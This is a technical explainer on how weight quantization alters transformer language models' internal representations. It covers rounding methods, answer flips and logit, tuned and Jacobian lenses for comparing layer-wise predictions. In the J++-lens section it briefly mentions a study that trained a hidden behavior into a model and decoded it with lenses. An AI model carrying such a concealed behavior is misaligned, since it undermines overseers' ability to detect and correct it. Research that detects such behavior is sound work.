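# How weight quantization changes the internal representations of transformer language models

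## What weight quantization changes in a transformer

Weight quantization stores a model's weights on a coarse grid of values, so that each weight takes fewer bits. Language models usually come with 16 bits per weight, and quantized copies commonly use 8, 4, 3 or 2. The main purpose is to save memory. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 175 billion weights of GPT-3 take 350 gigabytes in 16-bit form, while an Nvidia B200 graphics chip holds 192 gigabytes. At 4 bits, the same weights would take about 90 gigabytes. Quantization also speeds up text generation, because a chip that generates text one word at a time spends most of its time fetching weights from memory.

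Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model without retraining it. This takes little compute. In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) quantized models of about 175 billion weights in roughly four hours on one GPU. Weight-only quantization changes the weights slightly and leaves the rest of the model the same. At run time, the software expands each rounded weight back into a 16-bit number, then multiplies it by a 16-bit input, as in the full-precision model (the original, with its 16-bit weights).

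### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. An embedding matrix holds one vector for each vocabulary token. The vector for the token at a given position is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at that position to which every layer adds its output. The stream's value at one layer and one position is called a hidden state. It is a list of d numbers, where d is a few thousand in a mid-sized model.

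Each layer adds to the stream twice, once through an attention block and once through a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, write the layer as two equations. With z for the stream as it enters the layer, r for the stream halfway through and z′ for the stream as it leaves:

r = z + Attention(Norm₁(z))

z′ = r + MLP(Norm₂(r))

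Attention moves information between positions. Three matrices turn each position's input into a query, a key and a value. The block takes the dot product of each position's query with the key at that position and at every earlier one. A softmax turns these products into weights that sum to one, and the block uses the weights to average the values. A fourth matrix, the output projection, maps the result back into the stream. Each layer runs many of these computations in parallel, and each one is called an attention head.

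The MLP works on each position separately. Most current models use a gated version with three matrices, called the gate, up and down projections:

MLP(h) = W_down ( σ(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h) )

Here h is the normalized hidden state, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and σ is a smooth nonlinear function. A gate entry near zero suppresses the matching entry of the up vector, and a large one amplifies it. An error in a gate entry therefore rescales the matching up entry, including the part that was correct.

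Quantization rounds seven matrices in each layer: query, key, value, output, gate, up and down. Together they hold most of the model's weights. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) count 440 million weights in these matrices in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba with about 600 million weights in total. They count 1.41 billion in the same matrices in Qwen3-1.7B.

Before each block the layer normalizes its input. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen families use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight:

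RMSNorm(z) = γ ⊙ z / RMS(z), where RMS(z) = √( (z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²) / d )

The vector γ holds one learned number per dimension. Doubling every entry of z also doubles RMS(z), so the output stays the same. The output therefore depends on the direction of the hidden state but not on its length. If quantization only stretched a hidden state by ten percent, the next block would receive the same input as before. An error that changes the hidden state's direction does change that input.

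The model applies a final RMSNorm to the last layer's output, then multiplies the result by the unembedding, a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This gives one score, or logit, per token, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Hidden states in the middle of the network also have d entries, so the same steps can decode them.

### Rounding weights to a grid

Weight quantization rounds each weight to a point on a grid whose step size is called the scale. Lin and colleagues write this as Q(w) = Δ · Round(w/Δ), where the scale Δ is the largest absolute weight divided by 2^(N−1) and N is the number of bits. If a whole matrix shared one scale, a single large weight would make the step coarse for millions of small ones. Quantizers therefore use a separate scale for each output channel (one row of the matrix) or for each group of weights within a row, often 128 weights per group.

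Scales and offsets take up space, so a nominal b-bit format uses more than b bits per weight. According to Khan and T, a format with a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset per group of g weights uses b + 32/g bits per weight. A nominal 4-bit format therefore uses 4.25 bits per weight with groups of 128 and 5 bits with groups of 32.

A group of four weights, 0.70, −0.32, 0.11 and 0.04, illustrates quantization. Four bits can encode sixteen levels, and a symmetric grid uses fifteen of them, from −7 to 7. The scale must be 0.1 for the largest weight to land on level 7. (The formula above would divide by 8 instead of 7, but this is only a difference in convention.) With only the levels −1, 0 and 1, which fit in 2 bits, the scale must be 0.7. The last column gives the output when all four inputs equal one, which is the sum of the weights.

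| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | −0.32 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| 4 bits, scale 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 bits, scale 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

At 4 bits the individual errors are 0, +0.02, −0.01 and −0.04, and they partly cancel. At 2 bits three of the four weights become zero, so the output depends on only one input. The weight errors are fixed when the model is quantized, but their effect on the output varies from one text to the next. If the second input is 10 instead of 1, for example, the exact output is −2.35. The 4-bit weights give −2.20, which is close, but the 2-bit weights still give 0.70, which has the wrong sign.

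The number of bits alone does not determine the grid either. Khan and T use an asymmetric grid, which has an offset as well as a scale and runs from the smallest weight in the group to the largest. For the four weights above, 2 bits give the levels −0.32, 0.02, 0.36 and 0.70. The group becomes 0.70, −0.32, 0.02, 0.02, and the output for an input of all ones is 0.42. This output is still wrong, but no weight has been rounded to zero.

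### How the methods choose the rounded values

Round-to-nearest, the procedure in the example, moves each weight to the closest grid value without using the other weights or any text. Frantar and colleagues found that it works well enough at 8 bits but poorly below that.

GPTQ tries to preserve a layer's output rather than its weights. It runs a small set of calibration texts through the model to get the layer's inputs X, then looks for rounded weights Ŵ that minimize ‖WX − ŴX‖², the squared difference between the original and quantized outputs. It rounds the matrix column by column, and after each column it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to offset the error just made. A weight can therefore end up on a grid value other than the one nearest its original value.

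An error in a weight changes the output more when the weight multiplies a large input, so AWQ scales up the weights on such input channels before rounding and scales the inputs down by the same factor. This leaves the exact product unchanged but usually shrinks the relative rounding error. In the 2-bit example, doubling −0.32 gives −0.64, which rounds to −0.7. Because the input is halved, this is equivalent to a weight of −0.35, and the output for the input containing a 10 becomes −2.8 instead of 0.70.

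NormalFloat changes the grid of values that weights are rounded to. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero, so the 4-bit version, NF4, places its sixteen levels at quantiles of a normal distribution, close together near zero and far apart at the edges. The software rounds each weight to the nearest level and looks up that level's value in a small table.

SpQR identifies the small share of weights whose rounding would most distort the layer's output and keeps them at higher precision in a separate sparse list. It rounds the remaining weights in small groups, to a few bits each.

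Calibration text helps because it shows how large the inputs to each weight channel are, which is a better guide to which weights matter than the size of the weights. Lin and colleagues tested this by rounding OPT-6.7B, an older open model from Meta, to 3 bits and measuring its perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the actual next token (lower is better). Perplexity was 10.86 at 16 bits and 23.54 after round-to-nearest. Keeping 1% of the weight channels in 16 bits lowered it to 11.39 when they chose the channels by input size, but only to 22.37 when they chose by weight size. Choosing channels at random gave 24.23.

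The choice of method makes little difference at 4 bits but a great deal at 3, so any report of what 3-bit quantization does inside a model needs to name the method. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared four methods on Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They measured retention, the share of the full-precision model's above-chance benchmark score that the quantized model keeps. The median drop in retention from 4 to 3 bits was 43.7 percentage points with round-to-nearest, 12.7 with GPTQ, 10.8 with AWQ and 5.9 with SpQR. For Qwen3-8B at 3 bits, retention was 37.9% with round-to-nearest and 91.2% with SpQR.

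Some weights usually stay in 16 bits. Chang and colleagues note that all the methods they studied, including GPTQ, AWQ and NormalFloat, leave the normalization weights γ unquantized. There are so few of these weights that rounding them would save almost no memory. Khan and T also keep the embedding and the unembedding in 16 bits, which is common but not universal. When the original and quantized models have the same final norm and unembedding, any difference in their predictions must come from the hidden state that enters the final norm.

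A "4-bit" file uses more than 4 bits per weight because of the scales and the exceptions. In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) worked with Clef, a 27-billion-weight model from Cloudflare that picks an answer from a fixed list. The popular Q4_K_M format shrinks Clef from 54.06 to 16.59 gigabytes, or about 4.9 bits per weight.

### Equal scores, different answers

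People mostly judge a quantized model by its benchmark accuracy, which often barely changes at 8 or 4 bits. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) also counted flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Llama2-13b chat scored 53.54% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. A 4-bit GPTQ copy scored only 0.14 points lower, but 6.49% of its answers flipped, which implies that about 3.3% of the questions went from right to wrong and about 3.2% went the other way. At 8 bits, GPTQ flipped far fewer answers, between 0.26% and 1.40% across the five models they tried.

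Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel, even though a random disturbance ought to spoil more right answers than it repairs. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin, the gap in probability between a model's first and second choices. For Llama2-13b, the average margin was 0.72 on questions it got right and 0.435 on those it got wrong. Wrong answers are closer to a tie, so a small disturbance changes them more easily. 4-bit GPTQ quantization changed 14.4% of the wrong answers but only 6.1% of the right ones. Their figures also imply that nearly half of the wrong answers that changed became correct, compared with the one in three expected from a random choice among the other three options. We should therefore expect stable accuracy under this kind of noise, which makes it weak evidence that the model has stayed the same.

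Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) report much larger changes in *The Illusion of Equivalency*. They used llama.cpp, an open-source program for running models locally, to quantize Llama-3.2-3B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to formats from 8 down to 2 bits. They then measured correctness agreement, the share of questions that both the original and the quantized version get right. Vicuna-7B scored 52% on Winogrande, a test of pronoun resolution, both before and after quantization to a 6-bit format (Q6_K). But both versions were right on only 29.4% of the questions, compared with the 27% expected from two models with the same accuracy and unrelated successes. Each version alone was right on about 23% of the questions, so about 45% of the answers changed between right and wrong.

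This figure deserves little weight. Winogrande questions have two options, so a score of 0.52 is barely above chance, and even slight changes to a model that is close to guessing will change its answers. There may also be a problem with the baseline. Llama-3.1-8B falls from 0.811 to 0.642 on the science questions of ARC when quantized to 8 bits, then stays between 0.628 and 0.647 down to 2 bits. Rounding error grows as bits are removed, so a large drop at the first step with almost no change afterward looks more like a difference in how the team prompted or scored the original and quantized models than an effect of quantization.

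The paper's headline flip rate of 31.8%, for Mistral-7B on ARC at 6 bits, is one minus the agreement, so it also counts questions that both versions got wrong. The published accuracies, 0.808 and 0.710, imply a flip rate of 15.4%. The result for Mistral-7B on HellaSwag, a four-option sentence-completion test, is more believable. Accuracy rises from 0.457 to 0.476 at 6 bits, and about 6% of the questions flip.

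Blagojevich and Sunderland give firmer numbers, because they also measured how many answers change without quantization. The Q4_K_M copy of Clef gave a different answer from the full-precision model on 1,000 of 31,275 public questions. Of these answers, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 went from wrong to right, and 134 went from one wrong answer to another, so accuracy fell by 0.02 percentage points. Running the 16-bit weights in the same serving software as the 4-bit copy, instead of the reference software, changed only 156 answers, so quantizing the weights caused most of the 1,000 changes. As the margin account predicts, 89% of the changes were on the 17.7% of questions where the full-precision model gave its first choice a probability below 0.7.

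Small models are more sensitive to quantization. Khan and T applied round-to-nearest to Qwen3-0.6B and found that even the 8-bit copy changed 5.0% of the answers, although its accuracy was 49.5%, close to the original's 49.6%. The 6-bit copy scored 49.8%, but its answers differed from the 8-bit copy's on 15.8% of the questions. Accuracy reflected the damage only at 4 bits, where it fell to 36.8%.

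Counting flips, the answers that change after quantization, is more informative than comparing accuracy, because two models can have the same score but give different answers. But a flip count measures only the final output, and it changes only when a different option becomes the top choice. The original and quantized models can give the same answer from quite different hidden states. They can also have almost identical hidden states in every layer and still give different answers because the top two options are nearly tied. Neither accuracy nor a flip count is therefore enough to determine what rounding changed inside the model, or in which layer the change began.

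## Reading a prediction out of an intermediate layer

Applying the final norm and unembedding to the hidden state after an intermediate layer gives a layer-wise prediction. A model with 32 layers gives 32 such predictions at each position. Comparing these predictions between the original and quantized models shows the depth at which the two models begin to predict different tokens.

### The logit lens

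The simplest method, the logit lens, uses only parts that the model already has:

1. Run a text through the model and save z_ℓ, the hidden state after layer ℓ at one token position.
2. Apply the model's final norm, including its learned weights γ.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding W_U.
4. Apply a softmax.

In one line:

LogitLens_ℓ(z_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · Norm(z_ℓ) )

In a small example, d = 3 and the vocabulary has three tokens, "Paris", "Rome" and "the". Their rows in the unembedding are (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 0), and every entry of γ is 1. The hidden state (3, 1, 0) has a root mean square of 1.83, so normalization gives (1.64, 0.55, 0). The logits are 3.29, 1.10 and 2.19, and the softmax gives 69% for "Paris", 8% for "Rome" and 23% for "the".

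This can work because all layers add to one shared vector. If F_k is the update that layer k adds, the final hidden state is

z_L = z_ℓ + F_(ℓ+1) + … + F_L

The logit lens sets all the updates from later layers to zero (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*). It approximates the output well when those updates are small or mostly strengthen an existing prediction.

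Nothing in the architecture guarantees that multiplying an intermediate vector by the unembedding gives a meaningful prediction. The blog post that first made the lens widely known, *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), notes that a network could rotate the vector at every layer and still perform the same computation. Multiplying a rotated vector by the unembedding would give nonsense. The post suggests two reasons why trained models mostly avoid such rotations. First, a layer adds to its input, so directions stay the same by default. Second, weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, favors many small changes over a few large ones.

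Belrose and colleagues found some support for this picture in Pythia 6.9B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. In every layer, the update pointed slightly toward lower prediction error at least 95% of the time. Deleting any single layer except the first barely raised perplexity. But the logit lens skips all the later layers at once, and many small updates can add up to a large one.

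### What the lens showed on GPT-2

nostalgebraist decoded the 48 layers of the largest GPT-2, an OpenAI model with about 1.6 billion weights, on a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Later ones gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then better guesses that approached the final output, although some positions skipped a phase. After "model with 175", for example, the top token was "million" for a while and ended up as a comma. The actual next word was "billion". In most cases the model's eventual first choice already ranked high by the middle layers, even if the order of the top candidates was still wrong.

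The tokens decoded from intermediate layers almost never looked like the input. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so decoding the residual stream before the first layer roughly returns the input token. After one layer, the distribution was already closer to the final output than to the input.

In one puzzling example, the text used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and the model correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word low until the last few layers. nostalgebraist then decoded the position of the first "plasma" and found that the word kept an unusually high rank through the layers. The model had probably stored the word at the earlier position and copied it to the later one in the last few layers. A word that appears late in the lens output may therefore have been available to the model much earlier.

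These observations came from a few passages and one family of models, and the lens worked less well on other models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found no interpretable predictions before layer 21. An extension by nostalgebraist, which runs the hidden state through the model's last layer before decoding it, helped only partly. In more than half of the layers of OPT-125M and the multilingual model BLOOM, the top token was often the input token.

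The lens also favors some tokens regardless of the text. To measure this bias, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many positions, did the same for the model's final probabilities, and compared the two averages by their KL divergence. For a final distribution p and a lens distribution q, this is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

where the sum runs over all vocabulary tokens v. It is zero when the distributions are equal, and base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. Swapping p and q generally changes the value, so a published figure should state the order. On GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By comparison, the average outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models in the test, with 160 million and 12 billion weights, differed by only 0.0068 bits. With a bias this large, a token can gain or lose probability between two layers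 for reasons unrelated to the text.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer before decoding:

TunedLens_ℓ(z_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · Norm(A_ℓ z_ℓ + b_ℓ) )

A_ℓ is a d × d matrix and b_ℓ is a vector with d entries. The vector approximates the average of the missing updates, which the logit lens replaces with zero. The matrix corrects for differences in how layers represent the same information. Belrose and colleagues found that the covariance of the hidden state's entries differs more between layers that are farther apart. A few entries with very large variance can also appear abruptly. In Pythia 12B, layer 4 introduces two whose variance is much larger than that of the rest.

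Training starts from A_ℓ = I and b_ℓ = 0, which gives the logit lens, and leaves the model unchanged. It minimizes the average of KL(p ‖ q), where p is the model's final distribution and q is the tuned lens's output. Because the target is the model's output rather than the actual next token, the map cannot lower the loss by learning facts about the text that the model has not learned.

Belrose and colleagues trained the maps on held-out text from each model's pretraining data where they could get it, and otherwise mostly on the Pile, a large public text collection. They used 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, about 66 million tokens in total. Training a full set of maps took less than an hour on one machine with eight A40 GPUs. For a model with 32 layers and d = 4,096, the maps contain about 537 million learned numbers.

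On 16.4 million tokens of separate test text, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B. It also had much less bias, and it gave readable predictions on GPT-Neo and BLOOM, where the logit lens had failed. A tuned lens trained on one model can also work on a closely related model. A lens trained on LLaMA-13B did nearly as well on Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, as a lens trained on Vicuna. On general web text, the LLaMA lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than the Vicuna lens's, and on chat data there was no significant difference.

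The choice of lens can reverse a conclusion. Belrose and colleagues defined a question's prediction depth as the layer after which the top token stops changing, and expected it to be greater for questions that Pythia 12B took longer to learn. On QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, the rank correlation between depth and learning time was 0.585 with the tuned lens but −0.340 with the logit lens. The tuned lens gave the higher correlation on eight of eleven tasks.

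### Whether the lens and the model rely on the same directions

A lens could achieve low perplexity by relying on a feature of the hidden state that correlates with the final answer but that the model itself does not use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction in the hidden state whose removal most changes the tuned lens's output, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They removed a direction by setting the hidden state's component along it to its average over the dataset. They then removed the same directions in the running model and measured how much its final distribution changed.

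At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's effect on the lens and its effect on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. A separate test on Pythia 160M replaced the ten most influential directions with values from another text and checked whether the lens's output and the model's output shifted the same way. The shifts matched better in later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. These results are good evidence that, at least in small models, the tuned lens does not depend on features the model doesn't use. The model may still use directions that barely affect the lens.

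Causal evidence also supports the logit lens. *MicroLens* (2026) asked a model for capital cities and added the logit-lens direction for a different country's capital to the hidden state at the last token. From layer 7 onward, this changed the answer to that capital for 90% of 79 items. The added vector passed through the remaining layers to the output almost unchanged, as the logit lens assumes.

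### When the learned map does the work

The tuned lens can predict the output well from a layer that holds little of the prediction. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found this in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers. There, the matrix A_ℓ was close to the identity, and when they removed the vector b_ℓ, the tuned lens gave almost the same output as the logit lens. Its advantage over the logit lens therefore came from b_ℓ, which is the same for every text.

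In somewhat later layers, the map can turn a hint about the answer into the answer itself. One prompt required the model to identify a planet as Mars before giving its color. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onward, while "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. The logit lens gave uninterpretable fragments in the first 58% of the depth, then showed both "Mars" and "red". A tuned-lens curve that approaches the final answer early is therefore weak evidence that the model has already computed it. Decoding the same layers without b_ℓ is a useful check.

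### Jacobian lenses

Gurnee and colleagues proposed a different correction, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. It also multiplies the hidden state by a matrix before decoding, but the matrix comes from the model's own later layers instead of from training on the final predictions. Suppose we change one entry of the hidden state slightly. The change passes through the later layers and alters the final hidden state, both at the same position and, through attention, at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, with one column for each entry we could change and one row for each entry of the final state. The J-lens averages it over many texts and positions:

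J_ℓ = average of ∂z_(L,t′) / ∂z_(ℓ,t), for all positions t′ ≥ t

JLens_ℓ(z_ℓ) = softmax( W_U · Norm(J_ℓ z_ℓ) )

The logit lens is the J-lens with J_ℓ set to the identity. It assumes that every layer stores a concept along the direction it will have at the output, and the J-lens corrects this assumption. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that only the last layers need to match the unembedding, while earlier layers can rotate, amplify and mix what they pass on.

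For each text, the software makes one forward pass and d backward passes, where d is the model's width. It can batch the backward passes. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, but a lens fitted on only ten sequences still outperformed the other two lenses on their tests. The public collection *Jacobian Lens* has matrices already fitted to several open models.

Their tests used six kinds of prompt for which the model has to compute a known intermediate word, like "Mars" above, that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens placed this word among its top tokens more reliably than the logit lens on all six, though by only a modest margin on two. The tuned lens came last. They also measured the KL divergence between each lens's prediction and the model's next-token distribution. The tuned lens had the lowest divergence at every depth, and the J-lens had the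 highest through most of the network.

The J-lens is therefore a poor substitute for a layer-wise prediction. It indicates which words a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce now or later, averaged over many contexts. *Silent Alarm* (2026), a protocol for comparing models at different quantization levels, uses only the J-lens's top 100 tokens and does not treat its distribution as a next-token prediction. The interventions in *MicroLens* also suggest that the J-lens and the logit lens suit different tasks. The J-lens direction could change the answer at the last token only from layer 28, while the logit-lens direction could do so from layer 7. But the J-lens direction worked better for swapping one fact for another inside a computation, where the logit-lens direction succeeded on only 2% and 16% of items in two comparisons.

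*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), a replication attempt by a self-described beginner, found that the J-lens ranked the model's eventual top token lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested on GPT-2 small and in 22 of 23 on GPT-2 medium. This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' findings on next-token prediction. The J-lens also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead, which is harder to reconcile with its purpose. But the test covered only 60 prompts and two small, old models from a family on which the logit lens works unusually well.

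Later variants are designed to reduce noise in the matrix. Blank and colleagues (2026) introduced the R-lens in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*. It changes how the backward pass treats normalization and gated MLPs, because errors there can build up over many layers. Given the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens produced "Japan" at the word "sushi" from layer 2, while the J-lens did so from layer 14. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models they tried.

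The J++-lens uses a similar backward pass, but it sorts hidden states into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines these averages using learned weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues used it to decode the weight changes left by training a hidden behavior into Qwen3.5-4B. It ranked a word naming that behavior higher than the logit lens did in all 12 of their settings. Unlike the J-lens, it needs labeled example tasks to learn how to weight the averages, so its results also depend on the choice of tasks.

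### Choices that change the result

Some studies decode a hidden state without applying the final norm. In the small example above, this would give logits of 6, 2 and 4, and the probability of "Paris" would be 87% instead of 69%. The ranking stays the same because every entry of γ is 1 in that example, but it can change when the entries are unequal. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) gives another reason to apply the norm: for any positive factor, there is a network that computes the same function with its hidden states multiplied by that factor. The length of a hidden state is therefore partly arbitrary, and without the norm it would affect how confident the decoded prediction looks. Decoding the last layer should reproduce the model's own output exactly, so it is a quick way to check that the code neither skips the norm nor applies it twice.

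The hidden state at each token predicts the next token, so the choice of position matters. For a question with a one-token answer, the relevant position is the last token of the prompt. Averaging over all positions can hide a change in the answer, because at many of them the next token is punctuation or the rest of a word. The first few positions also have hidden states with atypical statistics, and many attention heads attend heavily to them whatever the text. The standard J-lens code therefore leaves out the first 16 positions.

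One can then compare whole distributions by KL divergence, or follow a single answer token by its probability or rank. KL divergence picks up changes anywhere in the vocabulary, including among tokens irrelevant to the question. The answer's rank is easier to interpret, but common tokens can rank high in every context. For each token, the final step adds the same constant to the logit on every input, and this constant tends to be larger for frequent tokens. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the replication found a median rank of 43 out of 50,257 for the model's eventual top token, but 910 after subtracting the constant.

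A study that reports only one layer should also choose it before looking at the results, because choosing the layer with the largest difference afterward would make almost any two models look different. *U-Space* (2026), for example, fixed its readout at two-thirds of the depth for every model, based on the range where Gurnee and colleagues had found the J-lens most readable.

### What a readout can miss

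All of these lenses describe a hidden state through single vocabulary tokens. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists this among the J-lens's limits, since many concepts take several tokens to write. Even when a concept has its own token, a short list of top words leaves out most of the vector. Gurnee and colleagues approximated hidden states with small sets of J-lens directions, usually at most 25, and these accounted for no more than 10% of the variance in any layer. Words with many meanings may also be harder to decode. On the antonym and translation tasks in *MicroLens*, words with more dictionary senses had worse J-lens ranks at layer 4.

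An early layer can contain information about a concept even when a lens produces nonsense from it. Blank and colleagues trained linear classifiers on hidden states to distinguish ten concepts, such as ten famous athletes. The classifiers generally reached 99% accuracy at earlier layers than those where either the J-lens or the R-lens produced the relevant word. A classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, so this result alone does not establish that the information in the early layers affected the model's answers. But when the researchers removed the R-lens directions for the intermediate words from only the first half of the layers, most of the models lost more accuracy than when they removed the J-lens or logit-lens directions, which indicates that at least some of what the other lenses had missed did affect the answers.

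The most serious limit for comparisons with a quantized model is that an error in the hidden state can leave the decoded prediction almost unchanged. In the small example, every row of the unembedding gives the third entry of the hidden state a weight of zero. The table compares the effect of an error on that entry with the effect of an error of the same size on the second entry.

| Hidden state | "Paris" | "Rome" | "the" |
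|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 0), original | 69% | 8% | 23% |
| (3, 1, 1), error in the third entry | 68% | 8% | 24% |
| (3, 2, 0), error in the second entry | 50% | 19% | 31% |

Both errors are about a third as long as the original vector. The error in the third entry affects the prediction only by slightly increasing the root mean square. In a real model, the unembedding has tens of thousands of rows, so almost every direction affects the logits to some extent, but some affect them far less than others. The later layers have their own weights and can respond strongly to these weaker directions. In Pythia 410M, Belrose and colleagues found that removing even the least influential direction changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. That is a small change, but rounding error can disturb all directions at once. An error that barely changes the decoded prediction at one layer can therefore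 change the prediction several layers later, after an attention block or MLP has moved it into directions that affect the logits more.

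## Setting up a fair comparison of the two models

A comparison of layer-wise predictions shows the effect of rounding only if the weights are the one thing that differs between the two runs. Differences in the input text, the software or the lens also change the predictions, and on a graph they can look just like quantization damage. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a quantized model and the exact 16-bit model it came from.
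2. Run the same token sequences through both, with the same attention mask.
3. Save the hidden states of both models at the same layers and token positions.
4. Decode all of them with the same lens.
5. Measure how far the two predictions differ at each layer, and compare this with the difference between two runs that ought to agree.

### Matching the models and their inputs

For a fine-tuned model, the reference is the fine-tuned 16-bit version, not the base model. If a developer trains a model for 4-bit weights and releases only those weights, there is no reference. Expanding the weights to 16-bit numbers doesn't create one, because it gives the same quantized model in a larger file.

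To be compared fairly, two quantization methods must also round the same matrices. *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) studies how quantization changes a preference learned in fine-tuning. It applies HQQ to the whole model, to the transformer layers alone, and to the output layer (the unembedding) alone. It compares NF4 with the HQQ version that leaves the output layer in 16 bits. If a format rounds the unembedding, decoding the hidden states of both the original and quantized models with the 16-bit unembedding isolates the change in the hidden states. Decoding the quantized model's last hidden state with its own unembedding then shows how much the rounded unembedding adds.

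Some quantization methods change the scale of values inside the model without changing its output. AWQ, for example, rescales the inputs to some weight channels, so comparing those inputs directly would show a large difference that rounding didn't cause. Chang and colleagues therefore applied the same rescaling to the full-precision model, which left its output unchanged, before comparing values inside the blocks. If a method rotates the residual stream, the full-precision model needs the same rotation.

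In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou and colleagues gave both models the same tokens and the same attention mask, which marks the padding added to make the texts in a batch equally long. Hidden states at padding positions are meaningless, so the team excluded them. They took 128 examples each from WikiText-2 (encyclopedia articles), HellaSwag and GSM8K (school math problems), with at most 1,024 tokens per sequence. They ran each HellaSwag context once with each of its four endings, giving 512 sequences, and put the same five worked examples before every math question.

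Both models should process the same fixed text instead of generating a continuation. Once they generate different tokens, their inputs differ, so their hidden states would differ even if their weights were identical. *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares models in different number formats such as bfloat16 and float16, avoids this problem by recording only the forward pass that produces the first new token.

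The saved values must also come from the same point in each layer in both models. Chang and colleagues decoded the residual stream after the attention block and after the MLP in each layer. Comparing one model's stream after attention with the other's after the MLP would add the MLP's effect to the apparent rounding error.

Errors caused by faulty quantization software can look like effects of low precision. Chang and colleagues left out 3-bit GPTQ for Llama3-8B because the latest version of their software package gave much worse perplexity. A quantized model's perplexity should therefore be checked against published values before its layers are examined. For Llama3-8B on WikiText, they report 6.14 at 16 bits, 6.56 with 4-bit AWQ and 8.19 with 3-bit AWQ. These checks should use sequences of the same length as the published tests. The 16-bit model's perplexity was 9.57 on FineWeb, a collection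 of web pages, and the team attributes the higher value to the use of shorter sequences there, 512 tokens instead of 2,048.

### Choosing a lens for the quantized model

The logit lens needs no fitting, so it decodes both models in exactly the same way if they have the same final norm and unembedding. Chang and colleagues used it, as did Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*. But it gives nonsense in the early layers of many models, where a large difference between the two predictions means little.

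A tuned lens is easier to read in those layers, but it has to be fitted to a particular model. Fitting it to the full-precision model and applying it to both shows how far the quantized model's hidden states have drifted from the original representation, but not whether information has been lost. If rounding applied the same rotation to every hidden state at some layer, the original lens would decode them badly, but a lens that first reversed the rotation would recover everything.

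Fitting a second lens to the quantized model tests whether a linear map can still decode the information. If the second lens recovers the prediction, the information is still there. If it doesn't, the information may be lost, or it may be in a form that no linear map can read. Refitting only the vector b_ℓ is a useful first step. If this alone recovers the prediction, quantization has mostly added the same offset to every hidden state.

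A tuned lens normally learns to match the final output of the model it is applied to. The quantized model's output includes quantization errors, so a good fit shows only that the lens can predict that output from the layer. Training the lens to match the full-precision model's output on the same text would test whether the quantized model's layer still contains the original prediction.

The best evidence on moving a lens between models comes from fine-tuning. Belrose and colleagues applied their LLaMA-13B lens to Vicuna-13B by copying only the learned maps and decoding with Vicuna's unembedding. It worked nearly as well as a lens trained on Vicuna. They suggest using a fixed lens this way to monitor how fine-tuning changes a model's representations. They also found that a lens fitted to one layer usually works on nearby layers of the same model with only a modest rise in perplexity, so a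 fixed lens can tolerate some change in the hidden states. But rounding weights to 3 or 2 bits can disturb hidden states far more than ordinary fine-tuning does, so the Vicuna result may not apply to models quantized that heavily.

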